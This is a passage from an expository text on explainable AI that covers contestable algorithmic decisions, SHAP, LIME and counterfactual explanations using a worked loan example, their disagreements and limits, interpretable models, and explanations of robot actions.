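Loi and colleagues think this serves the public better than telling individuals which factors affected their own cases. Such an explanation assumes that the decision ought to depend on those factors, and it can also mislead. An applicant who learns that she would have received the loan if she had been of another race will suspect discrimination, although the developers may have included race to make the system's errors more even between groups.

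Any system that predicts human behaviour will make some mistakes. A lending system, for example, will refuse some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that all of a system's decisions, including those based on wrong predictions, are justified if its goals and performance are justified and its owners apply it consistently. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged the fairness of people's shares by the institutions that produced them. Making an exception for one person would undermine the justification. In their example, a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery, but when the head physician's son needs it, an official sets the lottery aside and gives it to him.

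The argument is persuasive about favouritism, but the loan applicant is owed more than it allows. If she tells the bank that she defaulted while in hospital, she isn't asking for a personal favour. The bank could make the same exception for every borrower in that position, and consistency would then support her. Consistency also doesn't justify leaving a false entry in her file.

Babic and colleagues also look at patterns across many decisions. They imagine a queue of 100 patients for donated organs. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 are healthy black patients in their twenties, including a man called Tom at number 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, whatever the algorithm did. Someone might defend the queue if a coin flip had produced it, though they think chance is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.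 They leave open how much weight to give to a fair process and how much to the resulting distribution.

Another of their cases undercuts the claim that justification can do without explanation. A hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients are sicker, the policy is still justified. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in black patients, the policy may not be. The refusal rates are the same either way, so justifying the policy requires an explanation of how the measure works and where it fails, even if nobody explains an individual refusal.

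Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would make this kind of advance justification a legal requirement. They criticise regulation that mostly reacts after the event, and propose that developers of high-risk systems obtain a licence first. A licence could stop a badly designed system before it harms anyone, but the loan applicant could not learn from it whether a licensed system had used the right income figure.

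### Justifying a decision so that someone can contest it

Other proposals give the affected person a basis for disputing the decision. A decision is contestable if people can challenge it and the challenge can change the outcome. Alfrink and colleagues extend the idea to systems that stay open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision.

Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate framework lets users question a decision and receive answers suited to their questions. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the approach with two conversations. In the first, the bank cites the 45% limit and the applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised her income. The bank answers that it must hold everyone to the same rule. In the second, the bank cites experts who consider people with several recent defaults likely to default again. The applicant says that her defaults came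 from a short illness and that she has since repaid everything on time. The bank concedes that the generalisation may not fit her and offers a review. Her evidence works in the second conversation because it weakens the link between the facts and the conclusion, whereas she can contest a refusal based on the 45% rule only by challenging the figures or the rule itself.

*“Just” Algorithms* (2021) proposes that organisations should justify a system by showing that it complies with all the principles of European data protection law, such as fairness, accuracy and using data only for a stated purpose. According to the paper, the organisation's own assessment of the system's impact could supply much of this justification. The organisation would not have to start again with every complaint, but someone would still have to apply the general assessment to the complainant's case.

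*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to someone, with the possibility of a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. Without that possibility, a right to argue is of little use, because a bank, for example, can answer every complaint without changing anything.

French university admissions show this problem on a large scale. Tajouri and colleagues report about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities over places allocated through the national platform, Parcoursup. A single department may also receive 500 to 1,000 direct requests for reasons in a short period, and staff without time to answer them often send standard replies. The platform's designers say that it complies with the law. Many rejected applicants don't dispute this, but they believe that good students deserve a place on the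 course of their choice, and a legal justification does not address that belief. A university could answer them only by defending its selection criteria, which vary between departments and seem opaque to applicants.

According to *Let Me Take Over*, explanations alone do not make a decision contestable, since one also has to ask whether it was correct and permissible in its wider setting. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people cannot meaningfully challenge a system unless they understand how it operates. These claims are compatible. For example, an applicant can't correct a wrongly recorded default unless she knows that it counted against her, but knowing this doesn't tell her whether a real default should have counted. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, therefore want affected people to receive the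 rationale for a system as well as a description of it.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules that institutions apply to them so they can plan around those rules and speak up for themselves when something goes wrong. According to Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, she thinks merely describing the reasons behind a decision is not enough. Her argument fits the loan applicant well because it covers both preparing an application and disputing the result.

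Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, argues that those who exercise power over others owe explanations to the whole political community, whose members must be able to tell whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. This would oblige a public body to explain a system even if none of the people affected had complained, including when they couldn't complain because they didn't know it had been used to judge them.

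### A care robot with two rules

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that apply ethical norms themselves. If it worked, people could inspect the norm, the facts and the link between them inside the program. One tool for this is default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for rules that hold unless an exception applies.

Take an invented case. A home-care robot reminds a patient to take his medicine, he refuses a dose, and the robot must decide whether to tell the nurse. Its designers give it two rules:

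- **Autonomy:** Refused : ¬Report / ¬Report
- **Safety:** Harm : Report ∧ ¬Approved / Report

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A rule of the form A : B / C lets the robot conclude C if A is established and B is consistent with everything else it accepts. Under the autonomy rule, the robot should keep a refusal private unless it has concluded that it should report it. Under the safety rule, the robot should report the refusal if missing the dose could cause serious harm, unless it has concluded that it should not or a doctor has approved skipping the dose.

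Suppose the patient refuses a heart drug that he badly needs. The safety and autonomy rules both apply, and whichever the robot uses first blocks the other, so the logic allows two incompatible conclusions. The designers resolve the conflict by ranking safety above autonomy, and the robot calls the nurse. It can cite the rule, the facts and the ranking as its reasons, and its log can be used to confirm that these produced the call. The same reasons therefore explain and justify the decision, which is rarely the case with a trained model.

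If the nurse replies that a doctor approved skipping the dose, "not approved" becomes inconsistent with the facts the robot has. The safety rule then no longer applies, leaving only the autonomy rule. Unlike ordinary deductive logic, default logic allows a new premise to remove an old conclusion, which is also what happens when someone successfully contests a decision.

The neatness of the robot's argument depends on what its designers have already settled. The claim that a missed dose could cause serious harm might come from a neural network, in which case the transparent argument would rest on an estimate that nobody can explain. The ranking of ethical principles is also disputable, because a competent adult may refuse treatment even at great risk. The robot could cite its ranking but not defend it, much as MYCIN could only cite its rule about tetracycline. Babic and colleagues doubt that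 anyone can automate this part of a justification, since facts alone don't determine which ethical principle should take priority.

### Objections to demanding explanations

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that a demand for explanation should apply to a decision, not to the doctor or algorithm that makes it. Babic and colleagues agree, and offer justifiability as a way to meet it. But Robbins also argues that to judge whether a decision rests on acceptable considerations, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know the considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. For example, a law school could agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and use a model to find the combination that selects the most talented students.

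This is a good reply for a short list of inputs, but it is weaker for a model that reads X-rays, because nobody can list in advance every image pattern that ought to count. Even the law school must defend its weights, since different weights would lead it to admit different people. It can say that its weights best predict success, but then it must defend its definition of success.

Alex London's objection, as Babic and colleagues present it, is that people trust medical treatments mainly because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, and much less because anyone understands how the treatments work. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. If an infection model passed equally rigorous trials, it would seem odd to withhold it from patients because its developers could not explain it.

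Not all doctors accept this. Ursin and colleagues (2021) examined seven white papers from radiologists' associations. The French paper held that diagnoses must be justified, and that a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. Ursin and colleagues concluded that the four traditional principles of medical ethics are sufficient, and that explicability adds only a safety measure for AI's peculiarities. The French rule seems too strict for a well-tested model, since it would deny patients a second opinion that might catch a fatal mistake.

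London's argument is less convincing outside medicine. A patient who takes paracetamol wants the same thing as the doctor, and both can tell whether the pain has gone. A bank and a loan applicant have partly opposed interests, and a model that makes money for the bank may still treat the applicant badly. Good overall performance can also conceal an indefensible rule. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair organ-allocation system that lowers a patient's score by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. The example also shows why someone should examine a system's rules, because a trial that measured only average survival might never reveal this one.

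Another objection is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human decision-makers can't observe the processes in their own brains, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their decisions. According to this objection, if a stated, reviewable reason is enough from a judge, whose brain processes nobody examines, it should be enough from a machine.

This argument has some force against anyone who demands a complete account of every weight in a network. But judges have to hear both sides and answer arguments, and they can lose their posts for corruption, so people don't have to rely on a judge's word alone. A bank that wants similar treatment for its model would need to provide comparable safeguards. A faulty model can also repeat the same error for every applicant in the country, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles,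 and another officer may decide differently. The comparison might equally be a reason to ask more of human officials.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral purposes behind a right to explanation require something difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and she considers judging those systems by their outcomes instead. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust and contestability better than access to its inner workings. Babic and colleagues ask for less, since they would leave the justification to people.

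### Results that anyone can check

In mathematics, the extreme case, people can verify a machine's result without knowing how the machine found it. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language with every step explicit. Its small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows fixed rules of inference. An AI system may have found the proof through a search that no human could follow, but the checker needs only the written proof. Even a bribe would not affect the proof's validity. People still have to trust the checker's core and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

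Few decisions about people are as easy to justify as a benefit payment based on a fixed rule. If a benefit office pays everyone over 67 with an income below a set limit, it can show that a payment was right by citing the person's age, their income and the rule, whatever software produced the decision. Someone can still dispute the facts or the fairness of the limit, but neither dispute requires examining the software.

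Some allocations of places can also be checked. Parcoursup uses a method for the stable matching problem. In the textbook version, students rank courses and courses rank students, and a matching is stable if no student and course would both prefer each other to what they have. Anyone with the rankings and the final list can test every pair without knowing how the computer found the matching. The test would not show whether a university ranked its applicants fairly, which is what many applicants dispute.

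Predictions are even harder to justify, because they can't be checked when the decision is made. The hospital can later compare its infection model's warnings with laboratory results and learn how often they were right. The bank can check its predictions only for the people it lends to, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

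## Explaining a score or classification

A bank may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, but it can immediately investigate what produced a score by rerunning the model with different inputs. Most methods for explaining a score work this way, and they don't require anyone to examine the model's weights. The methods differ in which inputs they change and how they summarise the results, so one applicant can get several different explanations of the same refusal.

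A hypothetical bank uses a model that scores loan applicants on only two features. The bank lends to anyone who gets at least 70 points.

| Steady income | Settled address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 85 | approved |
| no | yes | 45 | refused |
| yes | no | 60 | refused |
| no | no | 40 | refused |

The applicant has neither a steady income nor a settled address, so she gets 40 points, 45 fewer than someone who has both. Lacking only a steady income lowers the score by 40 points, and lacking only a settled address lowers it by 25. These effects overlap, so lacking both lowers it by 45 rather than 65.

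### Dividing the blame

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs as credit or blame. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the features are the players. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, in this case the one with 85 points. It replaces her features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and notes how far each replacement moves the score. The result depends on the order, so the formula averages over every possible order:

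φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, n is the number of features, and S runs through every set of the other features. The score v(S) is what the model returns when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

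If income changes first, the score falls from 85 to 45, a loss of 40. If the address has already changed, the score falls from 60 to 40, a loss of 20. The attribution for income is the average of these changes, −30. The same calculation for the address gives losses of 25 and 5, so its attribution is −15. Together, the two attributions add up to the whole gap of 45 points.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular tool based on this formula. It argues mathematically that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three desirable conditions: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing Shapley values exactly is slow, since twenty features have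 over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates them from a sample.

The applicant learns that her lack of income counted twice as heavily as her address. A steady job would raise her score from 40 to 60, but she may read −30 as the value of a job and expect to reach 70 and get the loan. Missing income lowers the score by 40 points for a person with a settled address and by 20 for a person without one, such as her, and −30 is the average of the two effects. The calculation does not use the pass mark.

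The attributions also depend on which reference applicant the bank chose. If it compared her with someone who has a settled address but no steady income, she would be 5 points behind, all because of her address. If it compared her with someone who has a steady income but no settled address, she would be 20 points behind, all because of her income. Each answer is correct for its comparison. SHAP normally averages over a sample of people instead of using one reference, which makes the choice less visible, but the bank still has to choose the sample. A bank that compares her with its approved customers will generally send her a different explanation from one that compares her with everybody who applied.

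### Fitting a simpler model nearby

A year before SHAP, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which relies on the fact that a small enough piece of a curve looks nearly straight. LIME generates variations on a case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, by minimising

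Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is one of the variations, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

The refused applicant's example has only four cases to fit. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum starts at 80 points and subtracts 30 for income and 15 for the address, which matches the Shapley values. If each change to her data cuts a case's weight by a factor of ten, the deductions become about 22 and 7. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 20 and 5, the points she would gain by fixing each shortfall alone. A narrow setting is therefore more useful for showing her those gains, but the method does not specify that the bank should use one. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes LIME reproduce the Shapley values in general, and criticised LIME's usual settings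 as rules of thumb.

The inventors of LIME acknowledged that a model may be so nonlinear, even near the case being explained, that no weighted sum describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the user the result. The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the variations are a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

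Attribution is still useful, especially for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" in the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. Even inexact weights are enough for an engineer to see that such a program will fail on other data.

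### The smallest change that would have worked

Counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the blame. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the closest set of inputs that would have produced a different result. If x is the applicant's data, x′ an altered version and y′ the output she wants, the computer looks for the x′ that minimises

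λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises departing from the applicant's real circumstances. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d is the sum of the changes to each feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically lie 400 euros from the median, a rise of 200 euros counts as half a unit. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares favours solutions that change few features, so the resulting explanation is short.

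The applicant has three alternatives to her present situation. A steady income alone would give her 60 points and a settled address alone 45, so the nearest approval changes both. (The target has to be "approved" and not a score of exactly 70. With 70 as the target and a large λ, the formula would choose the 60, which misses by 10 points and still fails, over the 85, which misses by 15.)

The bank can now write, "With a steady income and a settled address, you would have received the loan." This keeps her from reapplying as soon as she finds a job, while she is still in temporary accommodation. But she doesn't learn that the job would earn her most of the points she needs, leaving her only ten short. She also can't tell whether the bank has good reason to consider her address.

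With more features, the answer depends heavily on how the computer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. They then searched for the closest values that would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, unscaled squared distance produced a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. For another, it produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. When they scaled each feature by its usual variation and used absolute differences instead of squared ones, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the test score dropped to 34.

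The same experiment exposed discrimination. For the black students in the sample, the counterfactuals included changing their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't matter, because it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the result.

### Too many routes, or none

There are usually many such changes. A refused applicant might succeed by earning more, borrowing less, finding a guarantor, or some combination of these. Wachter and colleagues saw this as an advantage and recommended giving people several counterfactuals. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) describes later algorithms that return tens or even hundreds of counterfactuals for one case and leave the user to choose. Even very similar methods can produce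 markedly different counterfactuals, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

A bank that refuses a loan has to choose which counterfactual explanation to put in its letter, and it has its own interests. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that there is no agreed meaning of "minimal change", so several explanations can all be valid. A bank whose model penalises women could therefore truthfully tell a woman that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that being a man would have too.

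Letters based on attribution have the opposite problem, since they may list reasons that don't show the customer a way to get approved. American law requires lenders to give refused customers the principal reasons, and many lenders comply by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examined this practice on lending data. In one case, the four features with the highest SHAP scores included the customer's age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which would not have led to approval at any level. None of the four offered a way to get the loan. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have led to approval, but the list omitted both.

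Cheon and colleagues would instead rank each feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval. For example, a customer with three loans could cut them to two, one or none. If the model would approve two of these three options, the number of loans scores two-thirds. The applicant in the worked example would score zero on both features, since neither change is enough alone. The researchers say that when every feature scores zero, either only a combination of changes will work or nothing will, and the lender should find out which.

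Their example of a hopeless case is a model that uses only whether people are over 60 and whether they have substantial savings. In the data, most savers under 60 repaid and most savers over 60 did not, so the most accurate model refuses everybody over 60. An older customer could double her savings without changing the result, so a letter that listed savings among the reasons would mislead her into trying to save more.

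### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in practice, which makes the differences between their definitions matter more. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

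The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. They measured agreement in six ways, such as how many of the top features two explanations share, whether they rank them in the same order, and whether they agree on the direction of each feature's effect. One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes, and labelled each defendant as high or low risk based on the score from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. With a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features each, and stronger still on news articles. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but two other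 methods had almost no correlation.

Disagreement does not prove that any method is wrong. In the worked example, −30 and −15 are correct averages, and −20 and −5 are correct figures for a single repair. But users often don't know what a method calculates. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these tools pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

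*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. This might produce a smoother model that is easier to describe. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that miss the same thing will also agree.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Suppose an applicant's score depends only on her income, and she scores 40 when the average is 70. Attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income gets −30. That figure would be the same whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

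Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method whose attributions add up in this way and which treats features separately when they don't interact. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which tracks a model's sensitivity along a path from a reference case to the real one. If someone sees only the attributions and has to say whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score, their worst-case rates of correctly recognising a rise and a fall can never add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

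The researchers proved this by showing how to construct a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the applicant. They kept the model's scores for people like her fixed and adjusted its scores for very different people until the attribution reached the chosen value. This requires a baseline that includes some people unlike the applicant, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently for the two groups. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but a simple weighted sum is not, and attribution works well for it.

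A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested the attributions on 20 cases per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment, and the results for Integrated Gradients also changed with the baseline. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images, and nobody could have known in advance where they would work.

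They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Checking whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features might take about 20,000 runs, given an assumption about how steeply its output can change. A credit model can easily be run that many times. In the worked example, four runs are enough to answer every question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another theorem, with a computer-checked proof. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining a model on the same data may shift its reliance from one feature to the other without affecting its accuracy. If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same when the bank retrains is wrong about one of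 the models. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. The bank could then truthfully tell the applicant that her income and her debt ratio mattered jointly.

### Models built to look innocent

A dishonest bank could disguise how its model makes decisions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of deception in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, starting with models that decided purely by race or, for German loan applicants, purely by gender. They disguised the models so that the explanations attributed the decisions to something harmless, while the decisions on real people stayed mostly or entirely the same.

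The disguise made LIME rank the harmless feature first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% of the German applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. It failed to rank race or gender first in 84% to 100% of cases with the simplest disguise, and in around 70% with a more elaborate one. The models disguised against SHAP also matched the original discriminatory decisions less often, in 75% to 91% of cases.

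The disguise works because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which a model can learn to recognise. It does not work against an auditor who looks at real decisions. If a model refused all women and accepted all men, the auditor would see this at once in the bank's records. Those records are much stronger evidence of how the bank treats people than an explanation the bank generates itself.

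### Reasons with a guarantee

Some researchers look for reasons that logically guarantee the result, instead of assigning each feature a share of it. An abductive explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

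The refused applicant has two such explanations. Without a steady income she gets 45 or 40 points, depending on her address, so the missing income alone guarantees a refusal. The lack of a settled address also guarantees one, because she then gets 60 or 40 points, depending on her income. She can see from these explanations why fixing only one problem would not help, which neither the attributions nor the counterfactual made clear. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed, and it must include at least one feature from every abductive explanation. Here it must include both income and address, as the nearest counterfactual did.

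*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this definition to show how badly SHAP can mislead. One of its example models has two features, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0. When both features are 1, only A matters, because changing B would not change the output. SHAP compares this case with the average over all four combinations, which is 0.75. Fixing A before B raises the expected output by 0.25, while fixing A after B lowers it by 0.25. SHAP averages these two effects, so it gives A a score of zero and attributes the whole difference to B.

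B does affect the average over hypothetical cases, and SHAP reports this average correctly, but a person who wants to know what determined her own result would be looking at the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected version that keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with a value based on the logical definition.

The main obstacle is computation, because a guarantee has to cover every possible combination of the remaining features. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), exact explanations are feasible for decision trees and lists of rules, but computationally hard to find for the large collections of trees that many lenders might prefer. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by building a much smaller network whose guaranteed explanations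 also hold for the original. *FAME* (2026) extends guaranteed explanations to a widely used type of image classifier, on a standard set of small pictures. Its explanations are sufficient but not always as short as possible, because exact methods don't scale to a network of that size.

Researchers can also train a network to produce explanations along with its predictions. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes networks that output a small set of features sufficient for each prediction, with little loss of accuracy.

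### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Explanations that come without a guarantee need to be tested. A common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a version scored from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the attributions match the model's responses perfectly. Another test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference in output. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, these tests are not equivalent, and a method designed to produce attributions that add up passes the second automatically.

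In the worked example, the Shapley values add up to −45, so they pass the addition test. But replacing the missing income with a steady one changes the applicant's score by 20 points, not the 30 that the attribution implies. A bank could report only the test that its explanations pass and call them faithful.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial data, for which the researchers set the right answers, and on real income and credit data. No method was best in all conditions. The study recommends that software show users which method it used and how accurate that method was, because choosing a method by reputation risks explanations that sound plausible but are wrong.

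Language models that describe another model's decisions in ordinary prose make this risk greater, because they can draw on general knowledge about what matters to a lender. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests for this by retraining classifiers, including one on the German loan data, without their most important feature. A language model that relies on general knowledge will still tend to name that feature, although the classifier can no longer use it. The evaluators then turn each explanation into specific predictions about what the classifier would do if the case were different, and check them. The same check could easily protect applicants. If a bank's letter implies that a steady income would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can change that input and see whether the decision changes.

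### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that organisations should instead use models people can understand. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and Carlson add that machine learning grew up on low-stakes problems such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements. They doubt that anybody ever needs an opaque model for a high-stakes decision, and complain that most people don't try to build one that people can understand.

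The researchers who invented the explanation methods accept part of this argument. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The worked example was easy to follow because the bank's model was simple enough to print in full, as a four-line table on the back of the letter.

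The bank could replace that table with a plain sum that starts at 80 points and subtracts 30 for having no steady income and 15 for having no settled address. Every score would change by five points (to 80, 50, 65 and 35), but every decision would stay the same. The attributions would also be true in the sense the applicant is likely to assume, because a steady income would add 30 points to anyone's score. At a different pass mark, though, the substitution could change decisions. At 62, for example, the old model would refuse a person with a steady income and no settled address, and the new one would accept them.

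Generalised additive models extend this idea by giving each feature a curve instead of a single weight and adding up the results. Some versions also include pairs of features, which would capture the overlap between income and address. How much accuracy they lose depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that they do worse where many features interact, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones. Matching neural networks is a modest standard, however, because collections of decision trees generally beat them on such data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) finds that additive models built from small neural networks often perform worse than both collections of trees and newer networks.

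Other readable designs come closer. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that matched the best opaque models on some datasets and fell slightly behind on others. On one dataset, it did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. One family of additive models and a method that searches for short formulas generally performed best at predicting quantities. The study also found that methods that search for the simplest model take much longer to train.

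Models described as readable may still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes that the curves and contour maps in leading additive models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. His alternative restricts each pair of features to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs. Users still have to inspect every component, and accuracy falls if they limit the model to a few.

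Rudin's position is therefore strongest for decisions like the applicant's. Loan data come in tables, an interpretable model often loses little accuracy, and the bank can measure that loss before choosing a model. If an opaque model is clearly better, the bank can query it directly for each refused customer and, for some types of model, compute guaranteed reasons. A hospital that reads X-rays with a large neural network has fewer options. An additive model of individual pixels is unlikely to match the network's accuracy. Attributions for images did no better than guessing in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, and exact guarantees cannot yet be computed for networks that large.

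## Explaining the actions of robots and vehicles

An engineer can find out what produced a credit score by changing one input and running the model again. This method is much less useful for explaining a robot's actions. Suppose a robot delivering a parcel from an office lobby takes corridor B, a 6-minute route, instead of corridor A, which normally takes 4. Engineers could alter the camera image slightly and learn which parts of it affected the steering, but the receptionist wants to know why the robot chose the slower route.

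A robot might take corridor B because it has a parcel to deliver and its software has registered that the door in corridor A is locked. Researchers call the information that the software has registered about its surroundings the robot's beliefs, and these can be false. If a faulty sensor reported an open door as locked, that report would still faithfully explain the detour, even though the detour was unnecessary. Nobody can give this explanation afterwards unless an event recorder stored the sensor reading. Event recorders are among the topics covered by the transparency standard IEEE 7001.

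An action may also serve a step that is hours away. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes software for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network needed the new configuration for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to rearrange anything. An operator who looked only at the afternoon's readings would have found no reason for the change.

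### Asking a simulated soldier

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a US Army training game that was one of the early systems to answer questions about its actions. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. If the player orders a platoon to clear a building, the program splits the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then divides the assault into floors and rooms, until each soldier has somewhere to go. Players who can't trace this process might conclude that their orders make no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes. The game therefore lets them click on any soldier during the replay after a mission and choose from a menu of questions about what that soldier's platoon was doing. The researchers called this feature "Explainable AI", a name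 the field later adopted.

The aim was to show a chain of reasoning from the player's order to the soldier's behaviour, much as MYCIN's WHY command led from a question to the goal behind it. In places, though, the program divided tasks differently from Army doctrine, even though the soldiers' movements looked the same, so an explanation taken from the Army manual would have sounded right to an officer without describing what the program did.

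A complete explanation of an action can be long, but asking why the system chose one option over another can shorten it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that explicitly store goals, beliefs and preferences ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention). In one example, an office assistant fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out, it preferred its own card to someone else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

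### Trying the alternative

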